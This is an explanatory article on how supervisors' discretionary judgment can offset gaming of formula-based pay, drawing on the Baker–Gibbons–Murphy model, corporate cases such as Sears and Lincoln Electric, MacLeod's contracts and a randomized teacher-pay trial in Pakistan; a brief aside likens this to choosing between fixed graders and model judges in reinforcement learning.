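# Subjective performance evaluation as a remedy for gaming, and the distortions it brings

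## Pay by formula, gaming, and the case for adding judgment

In subjective performance evaluation, a supervisor's judgment decides some or all of a worker's reward. Employers use it alongside or instead of pay by formula, such as a piece rate, a sales commission, or a bonus for reaching a profit target. Economists study it within contract theory, the branch of economics concerned with what agreements people can make and keep when one side cannot see everything the other does. *Objective versus Subjective Performance Indicators in Incentive Contracts*, a preliminary paper, cites a 2003 finding by Murphy and Oyer that nearly two-thirds of the companies in their sample based bonuses partly on subjective assessments of individuals.

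The usual setting has an organization that wants work done, a worker who does it, and a supervisor who watches the worker more closely than the owners can. In the simplest models, the supervisor just acts for the organization. Real supervisors have their own interests and blind spots, which cause much of the trouble with pay based on judgment.

### Why most jobs lack a good number

Ideally an employer would pay each worker for what the worker adds to the organization's value, including effects on other departments and on later years. For most jobs nobody can measure that. A company's share price, adjusted for movements in the whole market, gives some information about its chief executive's performance but almost none about a warehouse clerk's, because thousands of other things affect the price. The employer can count narrower things, such as units made, fees billed, or repairs sold. Such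 a count is an objective measure, a performance number that outsiders can verify, so a contract can tie pay to it and a court can enforce the contract.

Much of what matters in an employee's work can be observed but not verified. A senior banker may know that a colleague closes sound deals and trains the junior staff, yet be unable to prove it to a judge. A subjective evaluation is an assessment that rests on an evaluator's judgment and that a court cannot check. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, point out that investment banks spend heavily on these assessments even though fees are easy to count. The banks do so even for traders, whose results come in daily. Superiors decide the bonus that makes up a large part of a trader's pay.

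### Heinz, Dun & Bradstreet and Sears

Baker and colleagues open their paper with three companies that, in their phrase, "got what they paid for."

At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They delivered steady growth by manipulating the timing of shipments and prepaying for services. James Treadway described the methods in *Cooked Books* (1983), a speech he gave as a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Headquarters wanted earnings to grow 10 to 12 percent a year, and up to 40 percent of an employee's annual pay depended on profit goals. Divisions asked advertising agencies to bill them early for the next year's work. They also stopped shipping in the last week of the fiscal year and redated invoices to move sales into the next one.

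Managers on a profit bonus had a reason to use those tricks to lower the current year's profit, because headquarters set each year's goal from the last year's result. In Treadway's illustration, a division with a goal of $20 million that earned $24 million would face a goal of up to $28 million the next year. If it reported only $20 million, its next goal would be $23 million and it would have $4 million in reserve for a bad year. According to an SEC account of the case, the falsifications went on for seven years, sometimes raising reported income and sometimes lowering it, and added $16 million to reported income for 1979. Heinz's audit committee found no evidence that any employee sought or gained direct personal profit. That finding is hard to reconcile with a bonus worth up to 40 percent of pay, unless the committee had theft and kickbacks in mind, as Treadway seems to.

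Dun & Bradstreet sold credit reports by subscription, and its salespeople earned no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than in the previous year. Customers alleged that salespeople overstated how much of the old subscription they had used, so that a larger one looked necessary. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Dun & Bradstreet Investigated* that a company salesman had filed one of the lawsuits. Dun & Bradstreet denied the allegations. The judge's order in Weber (1990), *In re Dun & Bradstreet Credit Services Customer Litigation*, approved a settlement fund of about $18 million and changes in how the company dealt with its customers. The case settled before trial, so the allegations were never proved in court.

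The Sears case is the best documented of the three. Baker and colleagues describe the pay plan in its auto-repair shops as a share of the profit on repairs that customers authorized. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sears Offered Prizes, Trips*, a union official said the plan paid 3 percent of sales up to $110,000 and 6 percent above that. The state of California said Sears had also cut hourly wages and set strict quotas. Undercover state agents took cars to the shops for 18 months and, the state said, paid an average of $223 for unnecessary repairs. Sears settled in September 1992, still denying wrongdoing. The terms included up to $46.6 million in coupons for customers and three years' probation for its 72 California auto centers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sears to Repair Image With $46 Million in Coupons* (1992). The company estimated that the scandal was costing it about $700,000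 a day in lost sales.

These are all examples of gaming, which means raising a measure in ways that add little or nothing to the goal the measure stands for. Gaming can occur even when the numbers are accurate. Heinz's accounts were wrong, but Sears customers had actually paid the repair revenue, and an auditor could have confirmed all of it. Sears was harmed because some customers would not come back, a loss that commission statements did not record.

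Baker and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure was at fault, not pay for performance itself. Three scandals alone cannot establish that, since firms whose commissions caused no trouble do not get news coverage. The auto-parts chain Pep Boys put its mechanics on commission around the same time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Companies Rethink Sales Incentives in Wake of Sears Case* (1992), the company said that complaints about botched repairs had fallen because mechanics earned nothing for redoing a job. The same article describes other responses. Sears dropped its auto-center incentives, conceding that they had "created an environment in which mistakes did occur." The electronics chain Highland Superstores put its salespeople on salary. Kmart tried $100 bonuses for the auto-center salespeople with the best customer surveys, which replaced one numerical measure with another.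 An employer can weaken the incentive, revise the formula, or let someone who knows the work decide part of the pay.

### Distortion is not noise

A performance measure can be bad in two ways, and judgment is mainly a remedy for one of them. Suppose a mechanic earns a tenth of the repair revenue she brings in. In a cold week, many cars come in with dead batteries, so her revenue rises by $2,000 and her pay by $200. In a mild week, both fall back. When a measure varies for reasons the person measured does not control, the variation is called noise. It makes the mechanic's income risky, so she may want a higher base wage, but it gives her no reason to treat any car differently.

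Suppose a customer drives in with sound shock absorbers. If the employee says they are worn, she adds $300 to revenue and $30 to her pay, but the shop will probably lose the customer once another garage looks at the car. Distortion is this mismatch between what an action adds to the measure and what it adds to the goal. Averaging her figures over a year removes most of the noise but does not reduce the distortion.

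Older incentive theory dealt mostly with noise. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes the classic model as a tradeoff between incentives and insurance. He also describes newer models that leave out risk, including models of "get what you pay for" problems. Baker and colleagues take this newer approach. In their model, the performance measure is correct on average but still distorts incentives, because the worker knows on which days it is easy to raise and the firm does not.

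### Lincoln Electric

Lincoln Electric, a maker of arc-welding equipment, is the standard example of a company that ties pay strongly to both a formula and managers' judgment. Its factory workers earn a piece rate, a set amount for each item they make. Baker and colleagues report that in a typical year about half of a worker's pay comes from a year-end bonus, which depends on management's assessment of qualities such as cooperation, innovation and dependability. They put both pay and productivity at about twice the level of comparable manufacturers, or more.

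*The Lincoln Electric Company* (Jackson, Schuler and Werner, 2018) reports that each supervisor at the firm marks every subordinate twice a year on cards for quality, output, dependability, and ideas and cooperation. The company converts the marks to a score and forces each supervisor's scores to average 100. Most scores fall between 80 and 110, and a score above 110 requires a special letter to top management. The bonus pool comes out of profits, and a worker's share is proportional to the score. If the pool equals 80 percent of wages, a worker with a score of 95 receives a bonus of 76 percent of annual wages.

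By that arithmetic, the supervisor's rating affects much less than the famous "half" of a worker's pay. With the same pool, a score of 110 brings a bonus of 88 percent of wages and a score of 80 brings 64 percent. If two workers had equal piece-rate earnings but scores at these opposite ends of the normal range, their total pay would differ by about 15 percent. This is a serious incentive, but most of the bonus depends on the company's profits rather than the supervisor's opinion.

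The opinion is also less personal than it sounds. A production supervisor at Lincoln may have as many as 100 workers and little time to watch each one, so the inspection department helps to rate quality in the shop and the production control department helps to rate output. Lincoln traces warranty claims to the worker who caused the defect, and that worker may lose points or have to work off the cost without pay. A piece-rate worker who rushes can therefore be penalized under a set rule as well as by a supervisor's judgment. Lincoln also leaves a piece rate alone once it has set it, unless the work method changes for some reason other than the worker's own ingenuity. Heinz, by contrast, raised its profit goals after good years, and its managers learned to hide good results.

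Lincoln's record shows that a firm can combine a large piece rate with a large judged bonus for decades. How much the judged bonus contributes is unclear from that record, because Lincoln also has other policies, including a guarantee against layoffs and widespread share ownership.

### Three ways to use judgment

Lincoln's plan adds a separate bonus, based on the supervisor's assessment, to the pay set by formula. O.M. Scott, a former division of the conglomerate ITT, adopted a similar plan for its top managers after a leveraged buyout. Half of each manager's bonus depended on company-wide goals for earnings and working capital, and half on their superior's assessment of how well they had met personal goals.

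An employer can instead measure performance by formula and use judgment to decide how much weight the result gets. Employees then know how the firm measures performance, but not exactly how much the result will count. A supervisor who sees that a salesman made his figures by pushing customers into buying things they did not need can give that year's figures less weight. Baker and colleagues give the example of Bennett, Strang and Farris, a composite law firm in a teaching case by the consultant David Maister. Its pay committee gathered data on billable hours, fees collected, client origination and other measures, but declined to set explicit weights because it feared partners would work to the formula and neglect the firm.

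The same law firm had at first set pay by judgment alone. Its three founders divided the profits as they saw fit, and while the firm was small enough for them to know everyone's work, they could usually persuade an unhappy partner to accept their decision. This stopped working as the firm grew, and by the end of Maister's case the partners were complaining that the committee knew too little to judge them and that the system was not objective enough.

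No court will enforce a promise of any reward that depends on the firm's judgment, so the firm can always say the year's work was disappointing and keep the money. The promise is an implicit contract, which the firm keeps because it would lose future cooperation by breaking it. Lincoln Electric's president, George Willis, said in 1975 that the system would not operate unless employees believed management to be "trustworthy, honest, and impartial."

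### The value curve

The value curve plots a worker's true performance against how tightly pay is tied to a measure. At the left, where pay does not depend on the measure, the worker does what habit, pride and the fear of dismissal produce. A modest commission brings more effort, most of it honest, and the curve rises. As the stakes grow, tricks that were not worth the bother or the risk become worthwhile. The curve levels off, peaks and then falls, while the measure itself may keep rising.

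Sears moved from hourly wages to commissions and quotas within about three years and seems to have passed the peak of such a curve, although nobody measured the points in between. In the formal model of Baker and colleagues, the curve describes profit, which falls once incentives get too strong because the firm ends up paying workers for effort that does no good. The more distorted the measure, the weaker the best incentive, so an employer with only a distorted formula does best to tie little pay to it and accept the loss of some effort.

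Adding judgment could ease that tradeoff, though how much is an open question. If supervisors recognize gaming however high the stakes, the right-hand side of the curve flattens and the employer can safely strengthen incentives. But supervisors may catch only the cruder tricks, or workers may learn to game the supervisor as they once gamed the number. In that case, judgment only moves the peak of the curve. The employer can use somewhat stronger incentives than before, but performance still falls past that point.

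Developers of machine-learning systems also choose between a formula and a judge. In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, learns by trial and error. Each of its outputs receives a number, called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward can come from a fixed grader, which is a rule or program that scores an output the same way every time, such as a set of software tests. It can also come from a language-model judge, whose assessment of the output serves as the score.

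## How a discretionary bonus corrects a distorted formula

Baker and colleagues gave the value curve an exact form in a model with one firm and one worker, who deal with each other repeatedly. In each period, the worker's job either succeeds, which is worth 1 to the firm, or fails, which is worth nothing. The worker's effort, a, is the probability of success. Effort costs her γa², where γ sets how fast the cost rises. She and the firm both see whether the job succeeded, but neither could prove it in court.

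A court can verify only a cruder measure, such as whether she hit a sales target. She hits it with probability μa. The multiplier μ changes from day to day, and she learns it before choosing her effort a, but the firm does not. When μ is near zero, working harder barely raises her chance of hitting the target. When μ is far above 1, a little effort will probably hit the target but do little for the firm. The measure is right on average because μ has a mean of 1. The variance of μ, written v, is its average squared distance from 1 and measures the distortion.

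As an example with v = 2, suppose a mechanic spends two days in three on warranty repairs that bring in no revenue, so μ is practically zero. On the third day she serves paying customers and μ is 3. Over the three days, μ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.

### The formula alone

If the firm pays a bonus β whenever she hits the target, each unit of effort earns her μβ. She chooses a to maximize μβa − γa², which gives a = μβ/2γ. Their combined payoff, a − γa², is highest when a = 1/2γ, whatever μ is that day.

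The firm also pays a salary, set just high enough that the job is as good for her as the outside wage w. She therefore has to be compensated for her effort, and its cost comes out of the firm's profit. Since the average of μ² is 1 + v, expected profit per period is

[2β − (1 + v)β²] / 4γ − w.

This value curve rises with β, peaks at β = 1/(1 + v) and then falls. Baker and colleagues use γ = 3 and w = 0.02 in their main example. With those values and v = 2, the best formula bonus is 1/3 and profit is about 0.008. The mechanic puts in the ideal effort of 1/6 on the sales day and nothing on the warranty days. If the firm raised β to 1, so that she received the full value of a success every time she hit the target, her sales-day effort would triple to 0.5. That effort would cost her 0.75 and produce only 0.5, and the firm would lose about 0.10 per period.

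A firm that could reward success directly would get an effort of 1/6 every day and earn 1/12 − 0.02, or about 0.063. A firm that has to reward the distorted number instead loses nearly nine-tenths of that profit.

In this model, gaming is mild. The worker works too hard when the performance measure is easy to raise and too little when it is not. In *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, a retrospective on this research, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022) write that they would now start from a model with two kinds of effort, one of which can raise the measure without adding anything to the firm. Their example is the bank Wells Fargo, where sales goals led to two million fake customer accounts by late 2016. The main results also hold in the two-effort model.

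### Adding a judged bonus

The firm now also promises a bonus b whenever it sees that the job has succeeded. Each unit of effort earns the worker b + μβ, so her effort becomes (b + μβ)/2γ. With a bonus of 1 and no formula pay, she would choose the ideal effort every day, because she would receive the full value of a success.

If b has to be smaller than 1, the formula can make up part of the difference. Expected profit is now

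[1 − (1 − b − β)² − vβ²] / 4γ − w.

The first squared term is the loss from incentives that are too weak on average. The term vβ² is the loss from uneven incentives, which are too strong on some days and too weak on others. Only the formula bonus causes this unevenness. The sum of the two losses is smallest when β = (1 − b)/(1 + v), which is the old formula bonus multiplied by 1 − b, the part of the incentive that the judged bonus does not provide.

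So in this model, judgment replaces some of the weight on the formula rather than letting the employer increase it. Combined incentives can still rise a good deal, because the judged part does not encourage the worker to concentrate effort on easy days.

### Why the firm would pay

The discretionary bonus is an implicit contract, so the firm can renege and withhold b even after a success. In a single period, a selfish firm would always renege. The worker would expect this, so the promise would be worthless.

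With repeated dealings the firm has something to lose. Baker and colleagues assume that after one broken promise the worker never again believes in a judged bonus, though she will still accept formula pay. A firm that reneges saves b today and then earns only the formula-only profit in every later period. At a discount rate r, the rate at which the firm marks down money it will receive a period later, a loss of x in every future period is worth x/r today. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if

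b ≤ (profit with both bonuses − profit with the formula alone) / r.

This is the reneging constraint. With r = 8 percent and v = 2, it rules out the ideal bonus of 1. A firm paying that bonus would earn 0.063 per period instead of 0.008, but the difference of about 0.056 is worth only 0.69 today, less than the 1 the firm would save by breaking its promise.

Substituting the best β for each b and solving for the largest bonus that satisfies the constraint gives

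b = 2 − 4γr(1 + v)/v,

as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1 and the formula alone is profitable. In the example, 4γr is 0.96, so b = 2 − 0.96 × 1.5 = 0.56. The formula bonus drops from 0.33 to 0.44/3, or about 0.15, and profit rises from 0.008 to 0.053. The gain of 0.0448 per period, divided by 0.08, is 0.56, so the firm is just willing to pay.

With the combined bonuses, the mechanic's effort on sales days stays at the ideal 1/6, and her effort on warranty days rises from zero to 56 percent of the ideal. All of the added profit comes from the warranty work, which the performance measure does not capture.

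The result is sensitive to the discount rate. Without a formula, and with the same γ and outside wage, the largest discretionary bonus the firm can credibly promise is 1 at a rate of 5 percent, 0.89 at 7 percent and 0.69 at 8 percent. At 9 percent, it cannot credibly promise any bonus. The rate also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. A firm that discounts money at 5 percent and expects a 3 percent chance each period of parting with the worker behaves roughly as if its rate were 8 percent.

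In the model, a firm that expects less future profit has less to lose by breaking its word, so its promises become less credible and it relies more on formulas. Baker and colleagues interpret IBM's troubles in the early 1990s this way. As its mainframe business declined, IBM pushed employees into early retirement, gave up its policy of lifetime employment and began to measure each business unit on revenue, profit and cash. The sequence fits the model, but a company short of cash might have made the same changes for other reasons.

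### How a decent formula blocks the promise

The table gives the best contracts at several levels of distortion, with γ = 3, an outside wage of 0.02 and a discount rate of 8 percent.

| Distortion v | Formula bonus, used alone | Profit, formula alone | Judged bonus, both in use | Formula bonus, both in use | Profit, both in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.036 |
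| 1 | 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.008 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.17 | −0.006 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.012 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.057 |

At v = 0.5 the firm cannot use a judged bonus, although one would clearly help. The ideal profit is still 0.063, and the formula alone yields only 0.036. But the firm could still earn that 0.036 after breaking a promise to pay a judged bonus. Each cent of bonus it promises adds at most about 0.7 cents to the present value of its future profits, so it would rather keep the cent. The worker can foresee this and would not believe the promise.

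With these numbers, the promise is believable only when v exceeds 12/13, or about 0.92. A formula at that threshold earns the firm about 0.023, little more than a third of what is possible, but that is still enough to rule out every judged bonus. When v is between 12/13 and 19/6, the two bonuses are substitutes, so the firm pays more by judgment and less by formula as the formula gets worse.

Over that range, the firm's profit rises as its formula gets worse. A firm with no verifiable measure could promise a discretionary bonus of 0.69 and earn 0.056, which is more than a firm using both bonuses earns at any distortion from about 0.1 to about 2.4. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the parties might gain by making a formula impossible, for instance by making the measure prohibitively expensive to collect.

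That advice depends heavily on how the worker reacts to a broken promise. In the model, she stops trusting judged bonuses but still willingly works under a formula. But formula pay usually relies on trust too. Workers on a piece rate have to believe that the firm will not cut the rate once they speed up, which is why Lincoln Electric makes a point of leaving its rates alone. Baker and colleagues concede in a footnote that a firm caught reneging might be unable to fall back on a formula. If the worker would leave instead, the largest believable judged bonus at v = 2 would be 0.75 instead of 0.56, and profit would be 0.060. The formula would then no longer undermine the promise. The model cannot settle the empirical question of how often workers keep accepting a formula from an employer who has cheated them.

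### How a poor formula supports the promise

When v exceeds 19/6, or about 3.2, the formula alone earns too little to cover the outside wage. A firm that broke its promise would have to close the job and earn nothing. Within this range, improving the formula (lowering v) doesn't change that outcome, but it does make keeping the promise more valuable. The judged bonus therefore rises as the formula improves, which makes the two complements. The effect in the table is slight, with the judged bonus rising from 0.71 to 0.73 as v falls from 10 to 5.

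The gain from combining the two bonuses is much larger for a firm whose promises are on the edge of being believable. When the discount rate rises to 9 percent and the distortion v is 5, the formula alone loses money. Judgment alone fails too, because if the firm promises a bonus of 0.5, the future profit at stake is worth only 0.47 today, and no other bonus does better. Adding a formula bonus of 0.08 raises the value of that profit to 0.51, so the promise holds. The best combination is a judged bonus of 0.54 and a formula bonus of 0.08, which earns 0.049. Baker and colleagues find that at this discount rate the combination works for distortions up to about 10.3, although above 19/6 neither bonus is usable without the other.

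They see this mechanism at Lincoln Electric, where year-end bonuses came to about half of profits before taxes and bonuses, or roughly twice the company's after-tax profit. The firm could have kept a huge sum in any one year by withholding the bonuses. In their account, the piece rate helped make the workforce so productive that the firm's relationship with its workers was worth more than that money. They explain the bonus plan at O.M. Scott similarly. The buyout left the company with large debts to service, which gave it clear cash targets and therefore better objective measures, and the new owners increased pay based on subjective evaluation at the same time.

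A different prediction is that a firm will rely less on its judgments as they become less accurate. The law firm Bennett, Strang and Farris, for example, turned to objective data as it grew.

Baker and colleagues offer these cases as consistent with the model, but the cases don't test it. Nobody measured v at O.M. Scott or Lincoln Electric, and the model allows discretionary pay to either rise or fall when a formula improves, depending on whether the formula alone would have been profitable. A test would require knowing that in advance.

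### Judgment about the formula itself

So far, judgment and the formula have produced separate bonuses. Baker and colleagues also consider the case where a supervisor uses judgment to decide how much the formula result should count, as the law firm's pay committee did. In this version of the model, the firm learns μ after the fact but still cannot prove it to a court.

The ideal bonus for hitting the target would then be 1/μ. The worker would get 0.5 for hitting the target on a day when it was twice as easy as usual, and 2 on a day when it was twice as hard. Her effort would be the same on both days, and gaming would disappear.

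Suppose a third of days are easy, with μ = 2, and the rest are hard, with μ = 0.5. The firm can write a bonus of 0.5 into the contract, since it owes the worker at least that much every time she hits the target. On hard days it adds the remaining 1.5 at its discretion. With γ = 3 and a discount rate of 8 percent, however, the future profit at stake is worth only about 0.35, so no worker should believe the firm will pay the extra 1.5. For that promise to be credible, the discount rate would have to be below 2 percent.

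The firm does best to write a somewhat larger bonus into the contract than it would ideally choose. This makes incentives a little too strong on the easiest days, when they were exactly right before, so the first small increase does almost no harm. It also strengthens them on the hardest days, when they were much too weak. The worker still games the number at the extremes, but less than she would under the formula alone.

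This is closer to the hope that judgment would flatten the falling side of the value curve. However, it asks a lot of the supervisor, who has to work out afterwards how easy the number was to move that day. Baker and colleagues assume that she does this perfectly, though they admit that such judgments are likely to be incomplete or imprecise. The model also implies that, with discretionary weights, the employer is most tempted to cheat the people who did well in bad conditions, because it owes them the largest additions.

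### When firm and worker disagree

All these results assume that the firm and the worker see the worker's performance the same way, so if the firm withholds a bonus for a successful job, the worker knows the firm has cheated. Gibbons and colleagues would now call such a bonus "discretionary" and keep "subjective" for matters the two sides might see differently.

In real appraisals, a worker often thinks she did well while her manager says she did not, and she cannot tell whether he is lying to save money or honestly disagrees. MacLeod's *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (2003) analyzed this case. In the model, the firm and the worker each form a private impression of the work and then report it, and the contract can depend on both reports.

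If the firm keeps whatever the worker loses from a bad rating, it has a reason to give bad ratings. MacLeod's solution is to make the firm's cost exceed the worker's pay in at least some circumstances, so that neither of them keeps the difference. Economists call this money burning, though the money could go to a third party. Lang (2023) traces the idea to Malcomson (1984) and Carmichael (1989).

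*Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited* (Chen, Chen and Ho, 2016) sets out a simple version in which the firm and the worker each form a good or bad impression of her work. If the firm reports good work, it pays her a bonus, whatever she reports. If both report bad work, the firm pays nothing. If the firm reports bad work and the worker reports good work, the firm has to pay out more than the bonus, but none of it goes to her.

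Suppose the bonus is 100, a disagreement costs the firm 125, and when the firm sees good work, the worker also thinks she did well 80 percent of the time. A firm that saw good work but reported bad work would expect to pay 0.8 × 125 = 100, so lying would save it nothing. Suppose also that when the firm sees bad work, the worker thinks she did well 20 percent of the time. An honest bad rating costs the firm 25 on average, while a false good one would cost 100. The firm therefore has no reason to lie in either case, but 125 is wasted whenever it honestly reports bad work and the worker sincerely disagrees. Less money is wasted when their impressions match more closely.

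The worker's pay in this contract depends only on the firm's opinion. Her own report affects only what the firm pays, which keeps the firm truthful. MacLeod presented this as a general result. Chen and colleagues found that the proof was invalid and that the result can fail when there are three possible impressions instead of two. With two, it holds if the worker's impression adds nothing to what the firm already knows. When the worker has the more precise information, the best contract can do the reverse and make the firm's cost depend only on her report. Basing her pay only on the firm's opinion therefore works well if the firm is the better judge.

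MacLeod also found that pay should vary less with performance than it would if a court could verify it. Qian (2014), in *Three Essays on Subjective Performance Evaluation*, describes MacLeod's result as a contract in which the firm pays everyone the same except after the worst possible rating. Qian attributes this to MacLeod's assumption that a worker's wellbeing falls without limit as her pay approaches zero, which makes a rare but ruinous penalty a very effective threat. Without that assumption, the firm may do best to raise pay gradually with the rating, or to pay in full above some cutoff and nothing below it.

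MacLeod also finds that discrimination lowers a worker's performance as well as her pay, because she has less reason to try if she expects unfair ratings. A study that compares people with equal performance will miss the harm done through lower performance.

Few employers literally burn money, but a fixed bonus pool like Lincoln Electric's has a similar effect. The company saves nothing by marking one worker down, because the money goes to her colleagues. Qian warns that this gives workers a reason to sabotage one another.

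Subjective evaluation can also cause conflict. A worker who feels underrated may quarrel, slack off or quit, all of which hurt the firm. In *Subjective Performance Evaluations, Self-esteem, and Ego-threats in Principal-agent Relations*, Sebald and Walzl looked for this in a laboratory experiment with 186 participants in Copenhagen. Half of them were workers who clicked away boxes on a screen. Each worker had a partner who earned more when more boxes disappeared, and who watched the work and then rated it. Neither knew the exact score. Workers could take up to 100 points from their partner, giving up a quarter of a point of their own for each point they took.

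Among workers who believed they had cleared 60 to 80 percent of the boxes, the median worker responded to the lowest rating by taking 80 points from the evaluator when the rating set her pay, and 20 when pay was flat. When the rating matched the worker's own view, the medians were 12 points when it set pay and 0 when pay was flat. Sebald and Walzl argue that the threat of such conflict can make honest ratings credible even between people who will never meet again. The groups were small, with 12 and 13 workers in these two comparisons. Any evaluator whose opinion is lower than the worker's also faces this threat, even if the evaluator is right.

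### The supervisor the model leaves out

In the main model of Baker and colleagues, the firm itself observes performance and pays the bonus out of its own profit, so its only temptation is to keep the money. In a slight extension, they allow the firm's judgment to be distorted as well, and the firm then relies on it less. They suggest but do not develop a further model in which only a supervisor sees the performance and may not report it truthfully.

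In practice, a supervisor usually pays bonuses with the company's money to people she works with every day. She may want to avoid an argument or reward a friend, or she may overrate a subordinate who is better at looking busy than at doing the job. The reneging constraint does not prevent any of this, because it only stops the firm from paying too little.

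## Evidence that supervisor judgment reduces gaming

Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, compared pay based on evaluators' judgment with pay based on a formula in 234 private schools in Pakistan. The evaluators were principals and vice-principals, who had their own preferences and did not fund the raises themselves. Earlier trials had tested judgment and formula only together, and Andrabi and Brown believe theirs was the first in any sector to test them separately.

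### Three ways to set a raise

The schools belong to a large chain for upper-middle-class and upper-class families. *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, names the Beaconhouse School System as the partner. Each school followed one of three plans in 2018. Under the first, every teacher got a 5 percent raise. Under the second, the raise depended on the manager's rating of the teacher, and under the third, on her students' progress in tests.

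Both performance plans ranked teachers against colleagues at the same school and used the same scale for raises. The top tenth got a raise of 10 percent, the next 30 percent got 7 percent, the middle 45 percent got 5 percent, the next 13 percent got 2 percent, and the bottom 2 percent got nothing. Any difference in results between the plans should therefore come from how the school measured performance.

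The test-based plan compared each student with all students in the chain who had started at the same percentile. A teacher's score was her students' average rank in those comparisons over two terms, so starting with strong students gave her no advantage. Under the rating plan, managers could choose any criteria, but they had to give each teacher between four and ten in advance. These included improving students' spoken English, maintaining classroom discipline, and helping with administrative tasks or an after-school event.

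The ranking also kept managers from pleasing everyone with a high raise and the school from saving money by underrating a good teacher. Lincoln Electric's fixed bonus pool similarly keeps the company from saving money by underrating its workers. The trial therefore tests whether managers can recognize and encourage good work, but not whether an employer will keep its promise to pay for it.

### Equal test scores, different classrooms

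Test scores were about 0.09 standard deviations higher under both plans than under flat raises, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The table gives the main effects relative to flat raises. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap between the two plans at least as large as the one observed if they had the same effect.

| Outcome | Test-based pay | Manager-rated pay | p-value of the gap |
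|---|---|---|---|
| All test questions (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0.89 |
| Questions from the previous grade | +0.19 | +0.14 | 0.38 |
| Questions from outside tests | +0.12 | +0.09 | 0.43 |
| Love of learning (standard deviations) | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Wish to change schools (standard deviations) | +0.09 | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Classroom climate (7-point scale) | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
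| Student-centered teaching (7-point scale) | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Test preparation (minutes in 20) | +0.58 | +0.11 | 0.02 |
| Days at work in the year | +2.4 | +5.9 | 0.30 |

The final test also counted toward raises in the test-based schools, so teachers there could have coached students for it. But students gained at least as much on the kinds of questions that the chain's own exams never include, which came from the previous grade and from international tests such as PISA. Much of the learning therefore seems real. Teachers often graded the mid-year exams themselves, and these also counted toward test-based raises. When the researchers regraded a sample, they found little manipulation, and no more under one plan than another. Most of it was teachers raising students' scores just enough to pass.

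The plans differed more in how teachers got their results. The researchers filmed lessons and scored them on a standard rubric. In the flat-raise schools, teachers spent about 8 seconds of a 20-minute observation on practice tests, exam technique or talk about the importance of doing well. Under test-based pay they spent about 43 seconds, which is still only about two minutes an hour. Teachers on test-based pay also yelled and punished more, which lowered their score for classroom climate, and they involved students less. Manager-rated pay had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

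The clearest difference in the student survey was that students whose teachers were paid by test scores were more likely to want to change schools than those whose teachers were paid by manager ratings. They also reported less love of learning, though the difference from students whose teachers got flat raises was only marginally significant. The evidence that the two performance plans differed is stronger than the evidence that test-based pay left students worse off than flat raises did.

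Several of these gaps would no longer be statistically significant under a strict correction for the number of outcomes. Andrabi and Brown (2019), in *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers*, also did not fix their analysis before the trial began. They registered the design after the pay year had ended, when they had already looked at mid-year grades and video data. The registration lists the student survey among the secondary outcomes. It describes 155 schools and raises of up to 15 percent, while the paper reports 234 schools and raises of up to 10 percent.

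The reported effect of manager ratings on teaching has also changed. In an earlier version of the study, included in the dissertation *Essays on Personnel Economics in Low-Income Countries*, Brown (2021) reported that teaching methods improved. In the 2022 paper, the overall rubric score hardly changed. Teachers tailored lessons more to individual students, but they did so equally under test-based pay. Brown (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in a March 2025 CV, with "Employee" replacing "Teacher" in the title.

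### What the managers rewarded

Managers' judgment overlapped a good deal with the formula, which may be why the two plans raised scores equally. Andrabi and Brown asked managers to rate imaginary teachers who were in the top, middle or bottom tenth for test-score growth, classroom discipline and attendance. Score growth affected the ratings about twice as much as either of the other two. In the real ratings, managers also gave higher marks to teachers whose students progressed faster and to those who missed fewer days. They marked down teachers with harsh classrooms, but also tended to mark down those who let students talk more or spent more time on analysis.

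The researchers also asked teachers how a colleague who wanted a higher raise should spend ten extra hours a week. Compared with teachers on test-based pay, those rated by managers recommended spending more of the time on administrative tasks such as grading, monitoring duty and extracurricular activities, which their managers probably liked. The difference is small and only marginally significant, and it reflects advice about a hypothetical colleague, not observed behavior. Neither managers nor the teachers they rated thought that volunteering at after-school events helped much in getting a raise.

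Teachers reported no more favoritism under manager ratings than under test-based pay, although Brown found more gender bias when a rating affected pay.

These managers were probably better placed than most to judge teachers. They observed each teacher almost five times a year, about twice as often as American principals do, and the chain had rated its teachers every year before the trial. The trial also covered only one round of raises, so teachers had little time to learn how to impress a manager without teaching better.

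J-PAL adds that the changes in classroom behavior came mainly from teachers who had not chosen performance pay when researchers offered it beforehand. Performance pay also drew teachers with better records to the schools that offered it. Distortion might therefore be lower than in this trial at a school that used test-based pay for many years, as reluctant teachers left, though nobody has followed the schools long enough to know.

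### Noise and distortion in the same schools

Manager ratings could beat a formula in two ways. They might track effort more closely, which means less noise, or reward a better mix of work, which means less distortion. Andrabi and Brown tried to separate these effects using a 2002 model by George Baker. A teacher in the model chooses how much time to give to each of many activities. The average benefit to students is

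‖f‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ.

The list f gives each activity's effect on students, and g gives its effect on the teacher's pay. The lengths ‖f‖ and ‖g‖ measure the overall strength of those effects, and θ is the angle between the two lists. Distortion is 1 − cos θ, which is zero if pay rewards every activity in proportion to its value. Suppose drilling students for tests and encouraging their curiosity are equally useful, but pay rewards only drilling. Then θ is 45 degrees and cos θ is 0.71, so students benefit 29 percent less than they would if incentives of the same strength rewarded both activities equally.

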